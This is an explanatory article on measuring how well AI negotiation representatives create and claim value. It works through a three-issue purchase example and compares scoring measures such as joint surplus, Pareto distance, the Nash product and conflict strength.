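# Measuring value creation and value claiming by AI representatives in multi-issue negotiation

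## How trading across issues makes a deal worth more

In a negotiation, two or more parties with partly conflicting interests look for an agreement that leaves each of them better off than it would be without one. Some negotiations concern a single number, such as the price of a used car. In a multi-issue negotiation, the parties settle several terms together. For example, a company that buys machine parts and its supplier have to agree on a price, a delivery date and a payment date, and the two firms will rarely give these terms the same relative importance.

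An AI system (the representative) can conduct such talks for a person or organisation (the principal) with another party, human or AI (the counterpart). The principal wants to know how well the representative did, and anyone who develops or compares such systems wants to know how well they do over many test negotiations. The result depends on the representative's ability to find terms that give the parties more to divide (value creation) and its ability to secure a larger share for its own side (value claiming). The principal cannot tell from a good deal alone which ability produced it. Measuring the two separately takes some calculation, which is easiest to follow with numbers.

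### One purchase, three issues

Suppose an AI represents the buyer of the machine parts in a negotiation with the supplier. Price has five possible levels, and delivery and payment have three each, so there are 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 possible deals. The table shows how many points each level is worth, first to the buyer and then to the supplier.

| Issue | Levels (buyer/supplier) |
|---|---|
| Price | 0/40, 10/30, 20/20, 30/10, 40/0 |
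| Delivery | fast 40/0, middle 20/5, slow 0/10 |
| Payment | prompt 0/40, middle 5/20, late 10/0 |

To find what a deal is worth to a party, add up its points on the three issues.

Suppose that without a deal, the buyer would go to another supplier and the supplier to another customer, and each would get 20 points. Those 20 points are the party's reservation value, which is what it gets if there is no deal and so the least it should accept. A party's surplus is whatever a deal gives it beyond its reservation value. A deal worth 45 points to the buyer therefore gives it a surplus of 25, while a deal worth 15 would leave it worse off than walking away. Ten of the 45 deals leave one side below its reservation value. The other 35 are acceptable to both sides, though in six of them one side has a surplus of zero.

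The joint surplus is the sum of the two parties' surpluses, and a party's share is its own surplus divided by the joint surplus. The sum is meaningful only if a buyer's point and a supplier's point measure the same thing. The simplest interpretation here is money, with each point standing for $1,000 that the party would pay to have the term. The buyer would then pay up to $40,000 to get the parts quickly instead of slowly, and the supplier would pay up to $10,000 to avoid fast delivery. One step on the price scale moves $10,000 from one firm to the other.

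### What the trade adds

The obvious settlement is the middle option on every issue. The buyer gets 20 points on price, 20 on delivery and 5 on payment, and the supplier gets 20, 5 and 20. Each ends up with 45 points and a surplus of 25. The deal looks fair, and two tired negotiators would probably accept it.

Moving delivery from middle to fast gives the buyer 20 more points and the supplier 5 fewer. Moving payment from middle to prompt gives the supplier 20 more points and the buyer 5 fewer. If the parties make both moves, each gains a net 15 points, raising each party's surplus from 25 to 40 and joint surplus from 50 to 80. The price is unchanged and nobody has added money, so the extra 30 points come entirely from the buyer caring more about delivery and the supplier caring more about payment.

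This exchange is called logrolling. Each party concedes the issue it cares less about in return for a concession on the issue it cares more about. The two concessions have to be agreed together, because a supplier that accepted fast delivery and got nothing in return would see its surplus fall from 25 to 20, and so would have good reason to refuse. A representative that settles delivery before discussing payment has either already made the concession it could have traded or can no longer offer it.

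The two firms' points for price, by contrast, sum to 40 at every level, so whatever one firm gains on price the other loses. Bargaining over a fixed amount is called distributive, and bargaining that can increase the joint surplus is called integrative. Price can still help make a trade possible. Suppose the buyer's accounts department pays on fixed dates, so payment has to stay at its middle level. The supplier can still offer fast delivery if the buyer accepts a price one step worse, and the result is 35/30, better for both than 25/25. The faster delivery creates the added value, and the price change compensates the supplier for providing it.

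Swapping extremes does not always produce the best deal. Mumpower's *The Judgment Policies of Negotiators and the Structure of Negotiation Problems* (1991) distinguishes a "compromise" strategy, in which the parties split the difference on each issue, from a "horsetrading" strategy, in which they exchange extreme values on different issues. Depending on how the parties value the possible settlements, only one of these strategies, either, or neither may lead to an efficient and equal deal. In the table, the values of middle delivery and middle payment are exactly halfway between those of the extremes. Suppose instead that middle delivery were worth 36/9 and middle payment 9/36, because a nearly fast delivery gives the buyer almost everything it wants and hardly inconveniences the supplier. Splitting every issue would then yield 45/45 and beat the swap's 40/40. A representative's score should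 therefore depend on what the terms are worth to the parties, not on whether its concessions look like a trade.

### Six deals and the frontier

With the original numbers restored, six of the 45 deals deserve names.

| Deal | Price | Delivery | Payment | Surplus (buyer/supplier) | Joint surplus | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise | 20/20 | middle | middle | 25/25 | 50 | 50% |
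| Hard bargain | 30/10 | middle | middle | 35/15 | 50 | 70% |
| Price sweep | 40/0 | middle | middle | 45/5 | 50 | 90% |
| Even trade | 20/20 | fast | prompt | 40/40 | 80 | 50% |
| Firm trade | 40/0 | fast | prompt | 60/20 | 80 | 75% |
| Giveaway | 0/40 | fast | prompt | 20/60 | 80 | 25% |

A buyer's representative that pushes from the compromise to the hard bargain and then to the price sweep is only claiming value, because its principal gains 10 points at each step and the supplier loses 10. Moving from the compromise to the even trade creates value, which the parties split equally in this case, though they could split it differently. The giveaway contains the same swap of delivery for payment as the even trade, but the buyer concedes everything on price, and its surplus of 20 is lower than the 25 it would have had from the compromise. The firm trade also contains this swap, with the price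 entirely in the buyer's favor.

A deal is on the Pareto frontier if no other deal makes one party better off without making the other worse off. Of the 35 deals that both firms could accept, seven are on the frontier: 0/65, 20/60, 30/50, 40/40, 50/30, 60/20 and 65/0. In the plot below, G is the giveaway, E is the even trade, F is the firm trade, and "o" marks the other four frontier deals. C is the compromise, H is the hard bargain, and P is the price sweep.

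```
supplier's surplus
65 | o
60 |             G
55 |
50 |                   o
45 |
40 |                         E
35 |
30 |                               o
25 |                C
20 |                                     F
15 |                      H
10 |
 5 |                            P
 0 |                                        o
   +------------------------------------------
     0     10    20    30    40    50    60
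                 buyer's surplus
```

The five deals from 20/60 to 60/20 all have fast delivery and prompt payment, and differ only in price. Each has a joint surplus of 80, the most that the purchase can yield. The two end points do not fit this pattern. At 65/0, for example, the buyer gets fast delivery, the best price and payment at the middle date, but the joint surplus is only 65. The deal is still on the frontier because every other deal that both sides could accept gives the buyer less than 65. Compared with the firm trade, the buyer gains 5 points and the supplier loses 20. A deal can therefore be Pareto efficient without maximizing the joint surplus, so a scorer has to choose between the two standards.

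An advantage of the frontier over the joint surplus is that it does not require comparing the buyer's points with the supplier's. The compromise falls short of the frontier because other deals, including the even trade, give each party more points on its own scale. That would remain true if a supplier's point were worth ten times as much as a buyer's.

### From Follett's window to creating and claiming

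Negotiation scholars trace the idea that parties can do better than meet in the middle back about a century, to Mary Parker Follett, an American writer on politics and management. In *Constructive Conflict*, a lecture to a conference on personnel administration, Follett (1925) named three ways of dealing with a conflict. In domination one side wins, in compromise each side gives something up, and in integration both sides get what they want. She gave the example of a room in the Harvard library where someone wanted the window open and she wanted it shut. They opened the window in the next room, where nobody was sitting. This satisfied both of them, because the other reader wanted more air and Follett wanted only to keep the north wind off herself. The story became much better known than Follett. *Getting to Yes*, the popular 1981 handbook, retold it as a quarrel between two men and, as Kluwer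 Mediation Blog's *To Mary Parker Follett an apology from a fan* (2021) points out, credited her only in the acknowledgements.

The window example differs slightly from logrolling. Follett insisted that neither reader had sacrificed anything, whereas in the even trade each firm gives up 5 points to gain 20. The readers also found an option that had not been part of the dispute, opening a window in the next room. The purchase example has a fixed set of 45 deals, so it can test whether a representative finds the best combination of known terms, but not whether it would have thought of a new term, such as keeping stock at the buyer's own warehouse.

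The legal scholar Amy Cohen argues in *A Labor Theory of Negotiation* (2020) that Follett had a theory of industrial democracy, in which workers and managers come to value different things by running an enterprise together, and that later scholars mistook it for an early version of value creation. The argument is persuasive for Follett's writing on industry, and it identifies a real limit of any payoff table, which fixes what the parties want before they start talking. But the library story fits the later scholars' interpretation rather well, because the two readers' desires didn't change and were only more specific than a fight about one window suggested.

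Richard Walton and Robert McKersie put the idea into economic form in *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (1965) and coined the terms distributive and integrative bargaining. Cohen quotes their distinction between "issues", where the parties divide a fixed total value, and "problems", where the total can rise or fall. By that definition, price is an issue in the purchase, while delivery and payment are problems. Walton and McKersie also described logrolling, which they called utility matching: each side gives priority to the item that it values most and that the other side loses least by conceding. They knew that adding up gains across parties was theoretically suspect, because economists of the period held that nobody can compare one person's satisfaction with another's. They replied that such comparisons were "difficult but essential" and that people make them every day.

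In *The Art and Science of Negotiation*, Howard Raiffa (1982) gave one part to two parties with one issue and another to two parties with many issues. He rightly put a chapter on tradeoffs and concessions in the latter, since two parties with only one issue have nothing to trade it for.

The terms "value creation" and "value claiming" come from David Lax and James Sebenius. They adopted Walton and McKersie's distinction but dropped the word "integrative", which sounded to them like "something suppressed from a calculus course", as Sebenius later explained in a passage that Cohen quotes. They also widened the list of things that can make a deal worth more. Besides differences in what the parties value, it includes differences in their forecasts, attitudes to risk and delay, and capabilities, as well as shared interests and economies of scale. Lax and Sebenius (2006) date the first systematic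 study of differences in deal-making to Sebenius's work of 1980 and 1984 and to their joint book, which seems to give slightly too little credit to work on utility matching.

Lax and Sebenius open *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986) with a case in which the gain comes from the parties' abilities. Les Winston, a metallurgist, is being sued by his former employer, Ammetal, over a production process. In negotiating a royalty, Winston has raised his offer from 3 percent of his revenue for three years to 15 percent for five, and Ammetal has lowered its demand from 60 percent with no time limit to 50 percent for ten years. Neither will move further. Meanwhile, Winston has discovered a much cheaper process that will make Ammetal's planned new plant obsolete. In a joint venture, he could do the research he enjoys while Ammetal handled manufacturing and distribution and avoided the cost of a useless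 plant. The two sides can't get that gain by bargaining over the royalty alone, however skilfully they do it. Yet Winston can't simply announce his discovery, because Ammetal would take an unsupported claim for a bluff and might steal the process if he proved it. Lax and Sebenius draw their main theme from this case, an "inescapable tension" between the moves that create value and the moves that claim it.

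Creating and claiming, as used here, are things negotiators do, not kinds of issue. In a 2015 article, summarised in Indisputably's *Symposium Book Club*, a conversation between the law professors John Lande and Rafael Gely, Sebenius argued that no issue, not even money, is inherently distributive or integrative, because the parties can link it to another issue and gain jointly. The purchase supports his argument. Price is as distributive as an issue can be, yet trading it for fast delivery turned 25/25 into 35/30. Sebenius also held that creating and claiming are inseparable in practice, since how parties create value affects how they divide it. Lande was more cautious, expecting the link to vary a great deal from case to case and guessing that there was little evidence for any general rule. If he is right, there is more reason to measure the two separately, because a representative's success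 at one would be weak evidence of its success at the other.

In *Negotiation Analysis* (1992), Sebenius wrote that most negotiation analysts expect inefficient agreements and try to help the parties avoid them. *Negotiation Strategies under Sigmoid Preferences* quotes the passage, in which he contrasted this view with economists' incredulity. A classically trained economist might doubt that any of this needs measuring, since rational bargainers would hardly stop at the compromise when a deal that both prefer is available. The purchase shows how an inefficient agreement could come about. The buyer's representative knows that fast delivery is worth 40 points to its principal, but not that the supplier would give up only 10 to provide it. The supplier is equally uninformed about prompt payment.

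### Two results for one buyer

Suppose the buyer's representative negotiates the purchase in two separate tests, reaching the hard bargain in the first and the even trade in the second. The buyer's share of the total surplus falls from 70% to 50%, but the buyer's surplus rises from 35 to 40 because the total grows from 50 to 80. The supplier gains much more, going from 15 to 40, and the buyer would have done better still with the firm trade. Which of the two results should score higher, and on what measure?

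## Measuring how much value a deal creates

All the usual measures of created value score the even trade (40/40) above the hard bargain (35/15). They differ in how far apart they place the two deals, how they rank efficient deals against each other, and what information the scorer needs. They treat the two firms alike, so a deal's score doesn't depend on which firm the AI represented.

### Joint surplus as a fraction of the maximum

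The simplest measure divides the deal's joint surplus by the largest joint surplus available in the task. With b for the buyer's surplus and s for the supplier's:

```
normalized joint surplus = (b + s) / (largest possible b + s)
```

The largest possible joint surplus in the purchase is 80. The hard bargain, the compromise and the price sweep differ only in price, so each scores 50/80, or 62.5%. The even trade, the firm trade and the giveaway each score 80/80. Moving money from one firm to the other doesn't change the score, as should be the case for a measure of value creation.

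A higher score doesn't mean that both parties gained. Luban (1985) points out in *Bargaining and Compromise* that searching for positive-sum outcomes differs from searching for Pareto-optimal ones, since a positive-sum outcome is not always Pareto-superior to a zero-sum one. Moving from the hard bargain to the giveaway adds 30 points to the joint surplus, but the buyer drops from 35 points to 20.

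The measure also requires both parties' points to be in comparable units. Suppose the supplier's points had been written in units of $100 instead of $1,000, making every supplier figure ten times as large, and the scorer added the columns without noticing. The giveaway would now have a joint surplus of 20 + 600 = 620, the even trade 440 and the firm trade 260. The maximum would be 650, at the 0/65 deal, which gives the buyer nothing beyond its reservation value. The three deals, which all scored 100% before, would now score 95%, 68% and 40%. The scorer can correct this mistake when the points stand for money, but there may be no correct conversion when they stand for something like satisfaction. Scoring both parties from 0 to 100 only assumes that the best outcome is worth as much to one as to the other.

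The score also depends on reservation values. If each firm could get 40 points elsewhere instead of 20, each would gain 5 points from the compromise and 20 from the even trade. The compromise's score would fall from 62.5% to 25%, although neither its terms nor their value to each firm would change.

### The frontier and the distance to it

A scorer can avoid adding the two firms' points by checking whether the deal is on the Pareto frontier. This test requires only each firm's ranking of the possible deals. The three trades pass, and the compromise, the hard bargain and the price sweep fail.

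A pass-or-fail score, however, doesn't show how close a failing deal came to being efficient. *Rational Agents, Contract Curves, and Inefficient Compromises* (Kersten and Noronha, 1998) cites research in which only 10% of 90 pairs of negotiators reached an efficient agreement. The other 81 pairs would all score zero. In the purchase, the 35/30 deal, in which the buyer accepts a worse price for fast delivery, would also score zero, even though it improves on the compromise.

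Measuring a deal's distance to the frontier gives a finer score. The scorer plots each deal as a pair of surpluses and finds the nearest efficient deal. For the hard bargain, the nearest efficient deal is 50/30, at a distance of √(15² + 15²), or 21.2. The compromise is the same distance from the even trade. For the price sweep at 45/5, the nearest efficient deal is 65/0, at a distance of 20.6, but the supplier would lose by moving there. If the distance is meant to represent a missed opportunity for both parties, the scorer should consider only efficient deals that leave neither party worse off. The nearest of those to the price sweep is the firm trade, at 21.2.

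The distance also depends on which points the scorer includes in the frontier. *Reducing Cognitive Effort in Scoring Negotiation Space Using the Fuzzy Clustering Model* explains that the frontier can consist of the efficient deals alone, or can also include the straight lines between them if mixtures of those deals make sense. The line from 60/20 to 65/0 represents payment dates between prompt and middle, which two firms could choose, whereas a choice between two warehouses would not allow such a mixture. With that line included, the price sweep is only 18.2 from the frontier.

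Straight-line distance brings back the problem of units because it combines the buyer's gap with the supplier's. A proportional distance avoids this because it stays the same when the supplier's units change. The scorer multiplies both surpluses by the same factor until the deal reaches the frontier, again allowing mixtures. The hard bargain reaches it at 56/24 with a factor of 1.6, so the deal achieved 1/1.6, or 62.5%, of what was possible in that direction. The price sweep reaches the frontier at about 63/7 and scores 71%.

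Data envelopment analysis, a technique from operations research, makes similar proportional comparisons. Balakrishnan, Patton and Wilken (2016), in *Conceptualizing and Measuring the Efficiency of Negotiated Exchanges between Buyers and Sellers*, propose it for negotiations because it can combine the economic result with the parties' feelings about it and the resources they spent reaching it. That would help a principal who cares about how long the talks take. In its usual form, though, the technique builds the frontier from the best observed cases, so a deal's score can depend on which other deals are in the sample. A scorer with a complete payoff table can avoid this dependence.

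Kersten and Noronha object to treating the frontier as a constraint on negotiators. In their example, a union and a company bargain over salary and the number of widgets workers must make before they earn a bonus. An analyst finds five packages that the union likes equally, from $5,100 with 1,200 widgets to $6,600 with 4,200. He advises against offering one of them, $5,200 with 1,800 widgets, because no plausible company preferences would make it efficient. The union's senior negotiator offers it anyway. It is a visible concession, and it leaves room for later proposals that help the company without making the union worse off. This is a good reason not to mark a representative down for an inefficient offer in the middle of the talks, but a much weaker excuse for an inefficient final deal, at least in a test where the payoff table contains everything the principal wants.

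Kersten and Noronha also mention an experiment in which students who had reached inefficient deals saw an efficient one and didn't want to move to it. Their refusal could have been reasonable, because an efficient deal can be worse for one party than an inefficient one. For example, a buyer who has the compromise would be right to refuse the giveaway.

### Counting better and worse deals

*An evaluation of dependent variables in experimental negotiation studies* (Tripp and Sondak, 1992) scores an agreement by counting how many possible deals are better and how many are worse. A deal is better if one party gains and the other does not lose, which is the same Pareto criterion used for the frontier.

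Henke (2023), in *Value-Focused Negotiation versus Integrative Mindset*, gives the formula as follows:

```
Pareto efficiency = 100 × (Nw − Ns) / [(Nb − Ns) + (Nw − Ns)]
```

Nb is the number of better deals, Nw the number of worse deals, and Ns the number of deals worth exactly as much to each party as the agreed deal. Subtracting Ns makes sense if the other two counts include ties. The result is then the percentage of strictly worse deals among all deals that are strictly better or strictly worse.

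The score depends on how "worse" is defined. Henke's wording, which comes from a 1996 paper by Weingart and colleagues, counts a deal as worse if it is worse for at least one party. Taken literally, this makes 38 of the other 44 deals worse than the hard bargain, for a score of 86%. But 32 of those 38, including the compromise and the giveaway, would make one firm worse off and the other better off. It seems more sensible to apply the Pareto criterion in both directions, so that a deal counts as worse only if it is worse for at least one firm and better for neither. Then 6 of the 45 deals are better than the hard bargain and 6 are worse, so it scores 50%.

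This measure needs no common unit, and it can distinguish between inefficient deals. Two deals are better than the 35/30 deal and 15 are worse, so it scores 88%. The compromise has 7 of each and scores 50%. Tripp and Sondak counted deals instead of measuring the area under the frontier because, as quoted by Henke, "not all areas under the Pareto frontier contain potential agreements". Measuring the area would give a deal credit for beating points on the graph that nobody could have agreed to.

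A weakness of the count is that it depends on which options the test includes. Suppose the designer of the purchase test adds a fourth delivery date, so late that it is worth nothing to either firm. Of the 15 new deals this creates, none is better than the hard bargain and 6 are worse, so the hard bargain's score rises from 50% to 67%, even though no sensible negotiator would choose the new date. Counting only deals that both parties could accept would instead lower the original score to 5/11, or 45%, because one of the 6 worse deals in the original table leaves the supplier below its reservation value. Which deals are counted could matter more in a larger task. In the labor negotiation that Henke used, only 287 of 1,329 possible solutions were in the zone of possible agreement.

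Henke also applies the formula to one party's points alone and calls the result the "Pareto efficiency of the individual economic outcome". On the buyer's points, the price sweep scores 81% and the even trade 76%. These scores show how high each deal stands in the buyer's own ranking, but they have little to do with Pareto efficiency or creating value.

### The product of the surpluses

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to the two-person bargaining problem: the deal that maximizes the product of the two surpluses, b × s. He derived it from conditions that a reasonable settlement should satisfy, including that it should be Pareto optimal and should not depend on the scale of either party's utility. In his problem, as *A Geometrical Perspective for the Bargaining Problem* describes it, each player knows both players' payoffs for every possible transaction. A representative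 rarely knows that much during a negotiation, but a scorer with the full payoff table does, and can use the product to score the deal afterwards.

The hard bargain has a product of 35 × 15 = 525. The even trade has 1,600, the largest in the purchase, and the firm trade and the giveaway both have 1,200. If every supplier surplus were ten times as large, every product would be too, so the order of the deals and the ratios between their products would stay the same. But those ratios are a poor measure of how much more value one deal creates than another. The even trade's product is about three times the hard bargain's, while its joint surplus is only 1.6 times as large.

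The product does depend on where each scale begins. Multiplying the parties' total points, without first subtracting their reservation values, gives 65 × 25 = 1,625 for the price sweep and 85 × 20 = 1,700 for the 65/0 deal. Multiplying their surpluses gives 225 and 0, so the price sweep scores higher instead.

A larger drawback of the product as a measure of value creation is that it changes when the parties only divide the same total differently. Moving from the compromise to the hard bargain reduces it from 625 to 525, though the total value is unchanged. The product also doesn't show which side did well. The firm trade and the giveaway both score 1,200, but the buyer gets 60 from the first and 20 from the second.

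### Why no measure is neutral

*Measures of Joint Performance in Dyadic Mixed-Motive Negotiations* (Clyman, 1995) shows that no single measure can rate only the efficiency of a deal, regardless of its division, in every setting. For every possible measure of joint performance, there are settings in which adopting it makes particular divisions the best ones. Negotiators who want a high score then have an incentive to act against their own interest. Clyman notes that theorists had rejected joint profit as a universal measure for this reason, and he extends the objection to every alternative.

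The purchase shows how this happens. The table adds the 65/0 deal from one end of the frontier.

| Deal | Surplus (buyer/supplier) | Normalized joint surplus | On the frontier | Pareto efficiency | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise | 25/25 | 62.5% | no | 50% | 625 |
| Hard bargain | 35/15 | 62.5% | no | 50% | 525 |
| Price sweep | 45/5 | 62.5% | no | 50% | 225 |
| Even trade | 40/40 | 100% | yes | 100% | 1,600 |
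| Firm trade | 60/20 | 100% | yes | 100% | 1,200 |
| Giveaway | 20/60 | 100% | yes | 100% | 1,200 |
| 65/0 deal | 65/0 | 81% | yes | 100% | 0 |

The 65/0 deal is efficient and the best the buyer can get, but it scores only 65/80 on joint surplus. A buyer's representative aiming for a high joint surplus should therefore take the firm trade instead, which gives its principal 5 fewer points. One aiming for a high product should take the even trade, which gives the principal 20 fewer points than the firm trade.

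Tripp and Sondak's measure may seem to escape the problem, since it gives every efficient deal 100%. But consider the five deals with fast delivery and middle payment, which differ only in price:

| Surplus (buyer/supplier) | Better deals | Worse deals | Pareto efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25/40 | 2 | 14 | 88% |
| 35/30 | 2 | 15 | 88% |
| 45/20 | 2 | 13 | 87% |
| 55/10 | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| 65/0 | 0 | 6 | 100% |

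The joint surplus is 65 in each of the five deals. A supplier's representative that has reached 45/20 can still raise its score from 87% to 100% by conceding on price until its principal has no surplus. The pass-or-fail test has the same fault, since only the last deal passes.

*Focality and equality efficiency tradeoffs in bargaining* describes a choice among three contracts that pay two people (40, 120), (50, 50) or (120, 40). The equal contract is efficient, because switching to either of the others would cost somebody money. But its payments add up to 100 and multiply to 2,500, while those of either unequal contract add up to 160 and multiply to 4,800. The product therefore doesn't always favor equal division. A representative of the first person would score better on both the total and the product by accepting 40 for that person than by getting 50.

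Clyman's result rules out a measure that is neutral about division in every task, but joint surplus works well in one familiar kind of task. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* explains that if both parties value some resource linearly, they can use it for side payments, and if each has enough of it, the Pareto frontier becomes completely flat. Price is such a resource in the purchase, but its scale stops at 40 points. Suppose the scale continued for two more steps in the buyer's favor, to 50/−10 and 60/−20. With fast delivery and prompt payment, those prices would give surpluses of 70/10 and 80/0, and the 65/0 deal would no longer be efficient. If the scale were extended in the supplier's favor as well, every efficient deal would have a joint surplus of 80. Joint surplus would then be neutral among them, while the product of the two surpluses would still be highest at 40/40.

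The harm also depends on how people use the score. A developer can report joint surplus beside the principal's own surplus without giving the representative any reason to sacrifice the principal's surplus. But a representative trained to maximize joint surplus alone would learn to choose the firm trade over the 65/0 deal, which would lose its principal 5 points. It would also have no reason to choose the firm trade over the giveaway, even though the firm trade is worth 40 points more to its principal. In the purchase, that indifference could harm the principal much more than the bias that Clyman identified.

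### What the task lets negotiators create

A test's payoff table determines how much value there is to create, so a joint result means little without it. Majer, Schweinsberg and colleagues (2022), in *Conflict Strength*, offer a number that describes the table itself:

```
conflict strength = 1 − (joint optimum − compromise) / (individual optimum − compromise)
```

All three quantities are points scored by one party. The compromise is the party's score when every issue is settled at its middle level. The joint optimum is its score when both sides make every worthwhile trade and split the purely distributive issues equally. The individual optimum is its score if it wins everything. The coefficient is 0 when the parties' interests are fully compatible, and it is supposed to be 1 when they are directly opposed.

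Majer and colleagues illustrate conflict strength with a task by Murnighan and colleagues (1999), in which a city planner and a development company negotiate six issues. The task has two versions with the same story and issues. In both, the compromise gives each side 4,600 points and winning everything gives 9,200. The joint optimum is 7,900 per side in the "primarily integrative" version and 6,200 in the "primarily distributive" one. The conflict strengths are therefore 1 − 3,300/4,600 = .28 and 1 − 1,600/4,600 = .65. A value of .65 means that the cooperative incentive is 65% smaller than the competitive one. Majer and colleagues instead interpret it as meaning that the competitive incentive is 65% larger, which is a slip, since 4,600 is almost three times 1,600.

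Suppose one AI representative reaches a deal in the distributive version and another reaches one in the integrative version, and both deals are worth 6,200 points to each side. Both have a raw joint score of 12,400. That is the highest possible joint score in the distributive version, but in the integrative version each side could have earned another 1,700 points.

Dividing by the maximum only partly solves the problem. A representative that settles every issue in the middle would score 4,600/7,900, or 58%, in the integrative version and 4,600/6,200, or 74%, in the distributive one, without having discovered anything about the counterpart's priorities in either. To check their coefficient against real results, Majer and colleagues used a stricter measure, the share of the integrative potential that negotiators realized:

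```
potential realized = (average outcome − compromise) / (joint optimum − compromise)
```

Splitting every issue now scores zero in both versions. In the purchase, the hard bargain falls from 62.5% to 0%, the 65/0 deal scores 50%, and the three trades stay at 100%. Zero seems right for the hard bargain, because the buyer's representative has found no trade. Deals with a smaller joint surplus than the compromise get a negative score.

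Even this measure doesn't make different tasks equally difficult. Across the tasks Majer and colleagues could compare, negotiators realized less of the potential where conflict strength was higher, with a correlation of −.42. The exact strength of this relationship is uncertain because the correlation is based on 32 tasks (inferred from the test's 30 degrees of freedom), which also differed in other ways. Still, a representative that realizes 60% of the potential in a high-conflict task may have negotiated better than one that realizes 70% in an easier task.

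Two tasks can also offer different kinds of gains. The city planner and the developer have opposed interests on four issues but want the same thing on the other two, retail space and the choice of inspector. Agreeing on those two issues gives each side 1,500 points more than the compromise. Trading concessions on financing terms for concessions on subcontractors adds another 1,800 in the integrative version, but only 100 in the distributive version. A pair could therefore realize 94% of the potential in the distributive version just by noticing where they already agreed, which is a useful ability but a different one from exchanging concessions.

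The purchase has a conflict strength of 1 − (60 − 45)/(90 − 45), or .67, by Majer and colleagues' formula. That is close to the average of .70 for the 68 tasks they collected from 39 articles published between 2006 and 2021. The scores ranged from .42 to 1.00, so research on human negotiators has made little use of tasks where cooperation adds the most value. Tests that AI developers borrow from this literature would have the same gap.

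The coefficient also has limitations. In the variant of the purchase where middle delivery is worth 36/9 and middle payment 9/36, the compromise has the largest joint surplus of all the deals. The numerator is then zero and the conflict strength is 1, the same as when the parties can only divide a fixed amount. Yet the firms could still lose a lot of joint surplus by choosing slow delivery and late payment. Majer and colleagues also limit the coefficient to two-party tasks with symmetric payoffs, and they leave out the parties' outside options, which only 2 of their 68 tasks specified in a quantifiable way. If both firms' reservation values rose from 20 to 40, the purchase's conflict strength would stay at .67, but the largest possible joint surplus would fall from 80 to 40.

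## Separating wasted value from conceded value

A representative that aims for the largest share of the surplus will prefer the hard bargain (35/15) to the even trade (40/40), although the even trade leaves the buyer better off. Scoring by joint surplus leads to the opposite error. The firm trade (60/20) and the giveaway (20/60) both score 100%, while the hard bargain scores only 62.5%. A buyer who saw only those scores would think the giveaway was better than the hard bargain, even though the hard bargain is worth $15,000 more to the buyer.

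Some research on AI negotiators uses scores with this limitation. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) rates an outcome by its efficiency ratio, which is the outcome's total value to all parties divided by the largest total possible. A separate check asks whether each party does at least as well as it would with no deal. The giveaway has a perfect efficiency ratio and passes the check with 20 points to spare. These measures are reasonable for studying the protocols through which AI agents deal with each other, because a protocol's designer has no side to take, but the buyer cares about its own share.

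The buyer's own surplus ranks the three deals correctly, at 60, 35 and 20, but it doesn't explain why a result is poor. The compromise gives the buyer 25 points and the giveaway 20, and these similar scores have quite different causes. The representative that settled for the compromise never found the trade of delivery for payment. The one that agreed to the giveaway found that trade but also let the supplier have the best price. A developer would need to fix a different problem in each representative.

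### Splitting the buyer's shortfall

A scorer with the full payoff table can divide the buyer's shortfall into value that the representative failed to use and value that it let the supplier have. The split is not an established measure in negotiation research, but it needs nothing beyond the frontier. Let u be the principal's surplus in the deal and c the counterpart's:

```
F(c)           = the most the principal could get
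                 with the counterpart getting c or more
wasted value   = F(c) − u
conceded value = F(0) − F(c)
```

Wasted value is the surplus the principal could have gained without making the counterpart worse off. Conceded value is the surplus the principal gave up because the counterpart got more than its reservation value.

In the purchase, F falls in steps as the supplier's surplus rises:

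| Supplier gets at least | 0 | 5 to 20 | 25 to 30 | 35 to 40 | 45 to 50 | 55 to 60 | 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most the buyer can get | 65 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 0 |

Take the hard bargain, which gives the supplier 15. Among the deals that give the supplier at least that much, the best for the buyer is the firm trade, with 60. The buyer got 35, so its representative wasted 25 points. If the supplier had been held to its reservation value, the buyer could have had 65, so the representative conceded 65 − 60 = 5. The same calculation for all six deals gives:

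| Deal | Surplus (buyer/supplier) | Wasted value | Conceded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise | 25/25 | 25 | 15 |
| Hard bargain | 35/15 | 25 | 5 |
| Price sweep | 45/5 | 15 | 5 |
| Even trade | 40/40 | 0 | 25 |
| Firm trade | 60/20 | 0 | 5 |
| Giveaway | 20/60 | 0 | 45 |

In every row, the buyer's surplus, the wasted value and the conceded value add up to 65, because F(c) cancels out of the sum. The total shortfall is therefore 65 minus the buyer's surplus, and the only new information is how that shortfall divides between wasted and conceded value.

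That division distinguishes the compromise from the giveaway. Most of the compromise's shortfall is waste, so the buyer's representative should have asked what the supplier cared about. The giveaway's shortfall is all concession, so the representative should have held out on price. The division also distinguishes the hard bargain from the even trade. They are only 5 points apart for the buyer, but the hard bargain's 30-point shortfall is nearly all waste, while the even trade's 25-point shortfall is all concession.

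### Where the split depends on a convention

Moving from the compromise to the hard bargain, and then to the price sweep, is pure claiming, so each step should presumably lower conceded value by 10 and leave wasted value unchanged. The first step does this, but the second leaves conceded value at 5 and lowers wasted value from 25 to 15, as if the representative had found part of a trade.

This happens because the price scale has a limit. With fast delivery, prompt payment and the best possible price, the buyer has 60 points. It can get more only by taking back some of the payment concession, which leaves the supplier with nothing. Pushing the supplier from 15 points down to 5 therefore brings the buyer closer to its maximum of 60 but doesn't raise that maximum.

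The amount of waste can differ when it is measured in supplier points. If the buyer keeps at least the 45 points it has in the price sweep, the supplier could get as much as 30, in the 50/30 deal, instead of 5, so the price sweep wastes 25 supplier points. The compromise and the hard bargain also waste 25 by this method, so the three deals that differ only in price come out equal, as they should. But the buyer's shortfall from 65 should be explained in buyer points. Supplier points also don't always work better. For the mirror image of the price sweep, a 5/45 deal at the supplier's best price, the waste is 25 in buyer points and 15 in supplier points.

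The choice of units is a convention. The principal's units suit a principal that wants to know how much more it could have gotten. Someone who wants to know how good the representative is at finding trades should calculate waste both ways and be suspicious when the two figures differ.

The scorer also needs a convention for who would have received the missed gain. The compromise wastes 25 of the buyer's points when compared with the 50/30 deal, which gives the buyer nearly all the gain. The scorer could instead compare it with the even trade, on the grounds that two firms splitting everything equally would have split the gain too. The buyer would then have lost 15 points through waste and 25 through concession, the reverse of the figures in the table. One argument for the original comparison is that the supplier had already accepted a surplus of 25, so it should also accept 30. However, a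 supplier that learns how much the buyer wants fast delivery may well ask for more than 5 extra points in return.

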